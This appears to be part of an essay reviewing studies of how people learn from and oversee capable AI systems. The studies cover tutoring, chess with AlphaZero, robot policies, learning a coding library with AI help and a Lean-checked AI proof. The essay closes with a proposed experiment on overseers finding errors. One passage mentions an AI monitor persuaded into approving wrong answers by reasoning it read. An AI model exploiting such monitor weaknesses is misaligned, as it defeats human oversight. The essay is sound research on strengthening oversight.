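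Machines can sometimes describe a skill better than the people who have it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a child made a math mistake, each with a novice's reply and an expert tutor's. GPT-4o then wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. In an experiment with 456 novices, replies by those who had read these steps scored about half a point higher on a ten-point scale than replies by those who had read steps based on interviews with experts.

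The novices' gain came from sounding more caring, with no reliable difference in how useful their replies were. GPT-4o also graded the replies, so the novices may partly have learned what GPT-4o scores highly. The experiment gives little reason to expect help with the substance of the work, which an overseer would need.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn from a machine with superhuman skill comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play far better than any human. They searched its internal activity for patterns that lead to particular plans, and kept only those that were missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples.

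Four grandmasters then went through three stages:

1. They solved puzzles based on three or four of these patterns.
2. They saw the same puzzles with the moves that AlphaZero would play and the continuation it expected.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same patterns.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per stage | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
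| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

By these percentages, the four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 52 afterwards. The fourth player solved only one more. Schut and colleagues describe no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so easier puzzles or practice could explain some of the improvement. A solution also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

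AlphaZero gave moves without reasons, so the grandmasters had to supply the reasons themselves. The researchers asked them to write down their thoughts at every stage. In one position, AlphaZero's line was to attack with a bishop and then retreat it, which would draw a pawn forward and weaken the opponent's king. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but after seeing AlphaZero's line wrote that the detour "is clever as it provokes h6" (the pawn's advance). This is self-explanation in the sense of the classroom studies, but the experiment can't show how much it helped, because there was no comparison group that studied the moves without writing.

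The grandmasters' comments also show that a correct answer can hide incomplete understanding. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move at the first stage but missed part of the plan behind it. Others mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then played a more familiar move.

The players were among the strongest in the world, and the researchers had chosen ideas that seemed teachable. The result suggests that the best human experts can learn some superhuman knowledge. It provides little evidence about ordinary overseers, or about ideas that failed the test of teachability.

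### Predicting what a robot will do

Overseers also need to predict an AI system's behaviour. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, 39 people learned how two simulated robots choose their routes. One robot delivers packages and must decide when a detour around mud is worth the extra steps. Everyone watched the robots take their best routes, then practised on new maps. A control group of 14 only predicted each route, while 13 people also explained their predictions. The other 12 saw a wrong route, based on mistakes earlier participants often made, and had to explain and correct the error.

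The researchers tested everyone immediately, then retested the 30 who returned a day or so later. The two groups that had explained improved slightly between the tests, while the control group got slightly worse. This difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.59 for the number of correct routes), though the abstract presents it as evidence that explaining helps people remember. The data supported none of the study's six hypotheses.

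The experiment was too small to show that explaining doesn't help, either. With about ten people in each group at the second test, it would miss a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations more than half the time. Some participants also typed very short or nonsensical explanations, so asking people to explain doesn't guarantee that they will think of an explanation.

### Programmers who learned with AI help

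Overseers may have to build their skills while using the systems they are meant to supervise. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how using AI affects learning among 52 mostly junior engineers who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The engineers all completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz, but only some of them had an AI assistant for the tasks.

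Anthropic, where the research took place, reports that engineers with AI help averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67% (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). An effect of that size would put the average unaided engineer above about 77% of those with help. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which are about why code fails and so are closest to an overseer's work.

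How people used the assistant seemed to matter. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, about the same as those who worked without it, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. This fits the idea that people learn from reasons they have to apply themselves. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled from the start. If the two main groups were equal in size, only about 26 people had AI help, so few people used it in each way.

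Mistakes may be part of the explanation. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that the engineers without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio, which apparently helped them grasp its main ideas. Like a student whose teacher has marked a solution wrong, a programmer who sees an error message knows that a step is wrong and has to work out why. An assistant that prevents these errors also removes the chance to learn from them.

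The experiment covered less than half an hour of work with one library, so it can't show whether skills fade over years. It does suggest that organisations should not expect people to become good overseers just by approving AI-written code.

### A certified proof that few people understand

Lean users had certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of the proof's release in November 2026, far sooner than anyone could have read it. At one line every ten seconds, a person would need about 47,000 hours to read its 17 million lines, or more than 23 years of full-time work. A 76,000-line version followed five days after the release and would take about 211 hours to read at the same speed. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician not involved in the proof, confirmed both versions with computer checks, which he described that month in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized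 Riemann Hypothesis*.

The shorter version is much easier to study, but a reader still has to infer which of the 76,000 lines contain the main idea and why anyone would try it, because Lean checks only that each step follows from earlier ones. Chi's physics students similarly had to infer why a textbook treated a knot as "the body".

Two months earlier, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the real goal of mathematics is understanding, and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

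Their argument concerns the purpose of mathematics, and an overseer's purpose may be different. If she only needs to know whether a theorem is true, Lean's check is better evidence than her own reading of the proof. Her approval is then meaningful even without comprehension, contrary to what Bodkin and colleagues suggested. She still has to understand the statement well enough to see that Lean has verified the theorem she cares about, but that is far easier than understanding the proof.

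The medallists' argument applies more directly to oversight when no checker exists. Lean can't check a research plan, so an overseer's understanding may be the main safeguard. That understanding may also help the overseer with the next decision, such as whether the idea behind a proof would work on another problem.

### Whether understanding helps people find errors

People who understand a piece of work probably find more of its errors, but the evidence for this is indirect. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the group that understood Trio better was also better at debugging. That group had more practice at both, so the result doesn't show that better understanding led to better debugging. In the calculus experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who had written explanations reasoned better about questions that lacked necessary information, but they weren't reliably better at noticing that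 it was missing.

None of the experiments described here had overseers explain a piece of work before reading the model's explanation and then counted the errors they found. The order could matter because an overseer who reads the model's reasons first may write less herself, as the student teachers did. The model's reasons may also persuade her, as they did the AI monitor that approved wrong answers after reading the reasoning behind them. If she explains first, she has her own explanation to compare with the model's. But she could invent a convincing reason for a mistake, so it may be safer to ask her to explain why the work might be right or wrong.

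A test would need to measure more than the number of errors found, because explaining may make people doubt everything. Suppose 20 of 100 solutions contain an error. An overseer who only reads them flags 10 of the faulty solutions and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Another explains each solution first, and flags 14 faulty solutions and 20 sound ones. She has caught more errors, but she has also rejected more good work. Psychologists separate skill from caution with the measure

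$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of faulty solutions that the person flags, F is the share of sound ones, and z converts each share to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The reader's score is 1.3 and the explainer's is 1.2, so explaining made the second overseer more suspicious but no better at telling faulty solutions from sound ones.

The fairest design would randomly assign overseers to explain the work before seeing the model's explanation, to explain it afterward, or only to read the model's explanation, with the same total time for each group. Researchers could start with work that has an answer key, hidden from the overseers, and include some errors too subtle for most overseers to find unaided.
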